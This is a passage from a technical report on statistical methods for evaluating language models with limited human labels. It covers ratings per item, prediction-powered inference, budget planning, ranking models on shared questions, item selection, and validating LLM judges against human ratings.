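A second rating can pay off if each labeled item has a cost of its own, for example because someone has to translate it or remove private data first. With c_item for that cost and c_rating for the price of a rating, the best number of ratings per item is

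$$K^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{rating}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

If preparing an item costs four times as much as a rating and the two variances are equal, two ratings per item are best, but they save only 10% compared with one. A good judge increases the best number of ratings per item. If correcting with the judge's scores has already removed three quarters of σ_b², four ratings per item are best and save 36% compared with one.

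Experiments support both labeling more items and collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with the same number of ratings and found that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many. But *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest budget that gives reproducible results, once human disagreement counts, almost always had more than ten raters per item. The advantage of many raters was larger for measures that compare the full distribution of ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found more ratings per item efficient with such measures. For a plain average, it is usually better to spend the budget on new items.

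The share of answers that most people would approve can differ from the average individual rating. If 70% of people would approve each answer in a pool, the average rating is 70%, but a majority would approve every answer. One label per item estimates the average but gives little information about the share with majority approval, so an evaluator who wants that share needs several raters per item, mainly on disputed items.

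Prediction-powered inference does not determine which of these numbers matters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that it treats a single rating per item as the truth, even where several ratings are reasonable. They also show that forcing raters to pick one option hides cases in which they consider two acceptable. When they chose among five commercial judges for rating toxicity, the usual method, which compares each judge with a single correct label, picked one that performed 34% worse than the judge picked by a method that allowed for this ambiguity. The corrected average can still be a sound estimate of how raters answer, but the evaluator should decide beforehand whose answers count and how to treat items on which raters disagree.

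A judge's uncertainty can also reflect disagreement among people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agree with people more on texts where people agree with each other. Selective labeling will therefore send many disputed items to people. This is correct when estimating an average of individual ratings, because a label that is hard to predict adds the same variance whether the difficulty comes from the judge or from disagreement among raters.

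Extra labels may not fix poor rating procedures. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* repeated the labeling of nine widely cited evaluation datasets and found that the majority votes in three of them had zero reliability. In a smaller pilot, highly qualified raters did better. Where that is the case, a few expert labels are worth more than many crowd labels, even at a much higher price.

### Planning a mixed study

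An evaluator usually has to fix a budget before anyone rates anything. If n* human labels would be enough without a judge, and the judge scores N items, Kim's planning rule gives the number of human labels needed as

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^{*} - \rho^2}.$$

For n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.8, this gives 33 human labels with 200 judged items and 25 with 400. With a poor judge (ρ² = 0.1), doubling the judged items from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human labels only from 95 to 92.

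Many pairs of N and n give the same precision, and prices determine which is cheapest. The cheapest pair uses the best fixed labeling rate, with (1 − ρ²)Var(H) as the MSE. In the first example of this section, ρ² = 0.6 and n* = 500 again give 2,750 judge scores and 225 human labels.

The plan can also set a different labeling rate for each type of item. In Kim's example, there are two types with 500 items each, with ρ² = 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 human labels. The design with the fewest labels uses 33 on the first type and 61 on the second, 94 in total. A single rate would need about 101. A badly chosen split needs 195, with 150 on the first type and 45 on the second. Across the cases Kim examined, separate rates saved at most 12.9% of the human labels, and barely 2% when the values of ρ² were 0.6 and 0.3.

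The greatest risk is overestimating ρ². An evaluator who has the judge score 2,000 items and wants the precision of 200 human labels would buy 65 labels if they expected ρ² to be 0.7. If ρ² turns out to be 0.5, those 65 labels and the judge's scores give the precision of only about 125 human labels. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values first. Planning for 0.5 would have taken 105 labels, still little more than half of the 200 needed without a judge.

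## Do the same designs help to rank models or pick the best one?

A developer often needs to know which of several models is best, and the exact score of each matters less. A design that gives precise scores can still be poor at this. If A and B are the estimated scores of two models, the variance of the gap between them is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

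The designs in earlier sections reduce the first two terms. The covariance measures how much the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. It is usually positive when people label both models' answers to the same questions, because an unusually easy sample raises both models' scores. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels part of this shared error.

### Two models and 200 questions

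Suppose two models answer a large set of questions. Both are right on 70% of them, only model A on 10%, only model B on 5%, and neither on the other 15%. Model A therefore scores 80% and model B 75%. The evaluator can buy 200 labels for each model. The variances in the table have not been divided by 200, and the last column uses a normal approximation.

| Design | Variance of A | Variance of B | Covariance | Variance of the gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance of ranking B first |
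|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random questions for both | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.100 | 0.148 | 2.7 points | 3% |
| Separate random questions | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.348 | 4.2 points | 12% |
| Separate questions, judge-guided | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.232 | 3.4 points | 7% |

The last row assumes that a judge-guided design cuts the variance of each score by a third. Both scores are then more precise than in the first row, but the evaluator is about twice as likely to pick the wrong model.

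*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares shared and separate questions on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. It proves that neither design is always better, because the result depends on the covariances, but shared questions were generally better in practice.

They also apply PPI to the comparison itself. The difference between the two models' human labels on a question replaces the label, and the difference between their judge scores replaces the judge score. With the best weight and a large pool, the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between these two differences. If a judge's scores reflect how hard a question is but not which of two answers is better, they may predict each model's labels well and still save no labels in the comparison.

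The same substitution works for sampling. In the example, the two models' labels differ on only 15% of questions. An evaluator who knew which questions these were could label only those and cut the variance of the estimated gap by a factor of about seven. No evaluator knows the full set in advance, but when two models give identical answers, the evaluator can skip the question without losing any information about the gap.

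### A leaderboard of 19 systems

Liu and colleagues tested ranking on the 19 AttributedQA systems. They shuffled the 1,000 questions once per replay and used that order for every system. Each system had its own strata, and within each stratum they used the labels for the questions that came first in the shared order. Systems could therefore share many, but not all, of their labeled questions.

With 250 labels per system, allocating labels by judge scores lowered the MSE for 13 systems, but it picked the wrong system as best more often than proportional allocation did, in 2.79% of replays against 0.93%. The error rates were 14.21% and 10.10% with 100 labels per system, and 0.74% and 0.16% with 350.

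The main reason is that judge-guided allocation made the best system's score noisier. That system, RTR + rerank, had a true score of 71.4%, ahead of RTR-10 at 65.5% and RTR-12 at 63.3%. It was one of the two systems on which the judge was badly overconfident, and judge-guided allocation raised the MSE of its score by 51%. In its comparisons with the two runners-up, lost covariance explains only about 9% and 22% of the extra variance, and noisier individual scores explain the rest.

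Judge-guided allocation made most systems' scores more precise, but it increased the average variance of the gap between two systems' scores across all 171 pairs. Reduced covariance between the scores accounts for about 80% of that increase.

Liu and colleagues also ranked the systems with the pilot designs described earlier, using the Pooling estimator. The table gives the results at 250 labels per system.

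| Allocation | Best system picked | Pairs in the wrong order | True top three recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 99.07% | 6.68% | 96.16% |
| All labels by judge scores | 97.21% | 6.85% | 94.49% |
| A fifth spread evenly, the rest by judge scores | 98.67% | 6.41% | 96.08% |
| A fifth as a pilot, the rest by its results | 99.30% | 6.43% | 94.21% |
| Pilot, then the average of learned and proportional | 99.29% | 6.27% | 96.25% |
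| Pilot, then the average of learned and score-based | 99.40% | 5.99% | 95.86% |

The last design was best at picking the winner and ordering pairs, but slightly worse than proportional allocation at finding the top three. Averaging the learned and proportional allocations did at least as well as proportional allocation alone on all three measures. Pilots therefore look somewhat more useful for ranking than they did for single scores, though the gains are small and come from one leaderboard.

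Sharing questions helped more than any of these changes. When each system had its own question order, proportional allocation misranked 7.82% of pairs, compared with 6.68% when systems shared questions. Judge-guided allocation then did slightly better on pairs, at 7.66%, because without shared questions there was no covariance for it to reduce. It still picked the best system less often, in 96.04% of replays compared with 98.04% for proportional allocation.

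An evaluator comparing models should therefore label the same questions for all of them as far as possible, and use proportional allocation unless old labels show that another design picks the winner more reliably. The result might have been different if the winner had been a model like RTR-2, for which judge-guided allocation worked well.

### Choosing questions that separate the models

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, choose questions for the comparison from the start. They give each item a usefulness score, label the items with the highest scores, and use the same items for every model. They tested five such scores:

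- **Metric variance:** how much an automatic metric's scores differ between models on the item.
- **Metric consistency:** how closely the metric's ranking of the models on this item matches its ranking over the whole pool.
- **Output diversity:** how different the models' outputs are from each other, which requires no judge.
- **Difficulty:** how low the metric's average score is across models.
- **Item response theory:** a method from educational testing that estimates how hard an item is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The score is the product of the two.

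The main test used human ratings of translations in nine language pairs from WMT 2023, with subsets of 5% to 50% of the items. A second test used SummEval, which has 100 items and 17 summarization models. The table shows how many labels each rule needed to reproduce the full human ranking as accurately as a random subset did.

| Rule | Labels needed, WMT 2023 | Labels needed, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
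| Metric consistency | 71% | 71% |
| Output diversity | 77% | 89% |
| Metric variance | 81% | 83% |
| Difficulty | 85% | 74% |
| Item response theory | 87% | 99.5% |

The rules that depend on a metric work only if the metric is good. With BLEU and chrF, which only count overlapping text, they did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. Labeling 29% fewer items also doesn't necessarily cut working time by 29%, since translations with low metric scores tend to take longer to check.

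Because these rules always take the top items, the average human rating on the chosen items is a biased estimate of the pool average. The ranking can also be biased, because choosing the items on which a few known models do worst puts those models at a disadvantage. Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing by difficulty for this reason, and because hard items cost more to label.

### Searching for a single winner

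A developer who only wants the best model can stop spending labels on clear losers. Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, published in October 2026, do this for prompts that arrive one at a time. Their method keeps a probability pᵢ that each candidate i is the best. For each prompt, it treats every candidate's answer in turn as if it were the correct one and calculates how far the other answers would be from it. The chance of requesting a label is

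$$q=\max\Big\{\max_k \operatorname{Var}_{i\sim p}\big(\ell_i^{(k)}\big)\times \bar H(p),\ \eta\Big\}.$$

Here ℓᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is candidate i's loss if candidate k's answer were correct. H̄(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled to be 1 when all candidates seem equally likely to be best and 0 when one is certain to be best. The floor η keeps q from getting too small, but the method skips any prompt on which this variance is zero. After each label, the method divides every candidate's loss by q and updates the probabilities.

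The test covered ten datasets and more than 130 models. The method found the best model with up to 71.67% fewer labels than the strongest competing rule. To find a model within 0.1% of the best score, it needed 70.69% fewer labels on one question-answering dataset but only 0.67% fewer on grammar correction. To find one within 2.5%, it needed more labels than the strongest competing rule on two datasets, 20% more on one and 28% more on the other.

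These labels were reference answers, and an automatic similarity measure compared each candidate's answer with them, so one label was enough to score every candidate on a question. When people have to rate each answer separately, a question needs as many labels as there are candidates, so the savings may not carry over to human ratings.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) covers the case where all prompts are available from the start. Its method, Select-LLM, first picks the prompts the models disagree on most, then those that best separate the leading candidates. On 23 datasets, it identified the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

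*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) produces a full ranking from human preferences. It combines a sorting algorithm, which picks the next two models to compare, with the betting method behind confidence sequences. With 19 models, a standard merge sort needs at most 64 of the 171 possible pairs. For each pair, the method places one bet on each model and stops labeling when either bet has grown to 1/α times its starting stake, where α is the tolerated chance of naming the worse model.

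The method selects more of the prompts on which a language model predicts a clear human preference, also draws some prompts from the original distribution, and reweights the results. Bad predictions can increase the number of comparisons it needs but can't raise the error rate above α. If people prefer one model 60% of the time on every prompt, the paper's formula implies about 150 comparisons at α = 5%. If the rate is instead 90% on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half, ideal prompt selection lowers the number to about 110.

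In the experiments, the method produced accurate rankings with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget. Some of the savings came from skipping pairs and stopping early, so this figure doesn't measure the value of prompt selection alone.

### Choosing items to check the judge

Before relying on the judge, a developer may want to know how well its scores track human ratings. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, which is high when raters give similar scores to the same item and the items differ from each other. The earlier estimators don't apply directly because this correlation isn't a plain average.

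Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, published in June 2026, use other AI models as stand-ins for people:

1. Have several other models score the whole pool, and calculate how well the judge agrees with them.
2. Draw 20 random subsets of the size the label budget allows.
3. Choose the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement over the pool.
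4. Have people label that subset, and calculate the judge's agreement with them.

The researchers tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, with 5 to 50 labels and four measures of agreement. The method's average error was 18.7% lower than that of random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, it needed 25 expert labels instead of 50, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

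However, the method was closer to the truth than a random subset in only 53.8% of individual trials. For the intraclass correlation, that share fell from 64% with 5 labels to 48% with 50. Much of the average gain therefore seems to come from avoiding very unrepresentative samples when labels are scarce. The method also does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, and it can fail if the items on which the judge agrees with other models differ from those on which it agrees with people.

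*Metric Match* also beat stratified sampling, but the stratified version took equal numbers of items from each level of judge score and did not weight the results by stratum size. This made it a weaker baseline than the stratified designs earlier in this report.

Some of the same researchers had compared seven ways of choosing items in 2025, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues). The paper reports up to 41% better precision than random sampling for the intraclass correlation. It also reports that sampling based on clusters of items did best, with up to 31% better estimates at small budgets. Its bound on the number of labels needed assumes normally distributed scores and a fairly large sample.

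If the measure of reliability is an average, such as the mean distance between judge and human ratings, ordinary stratification works without new theory. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, applied it to judges that rate how relevant documents are to a search query. They tested three open models on three search collections and compared several ways to form the strata. The judge's rating predicted its errors much better than its token probabilities did.

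The procedure uses proportional allocation and stops when the margin of error falls to 0.05. It needed up to 85% fewer human labels than simple random sampling. But it recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every label, so it can stop too early. An evaluator who uses it should set a minimum number of labels for each stratum, or fix the sample size in advance.
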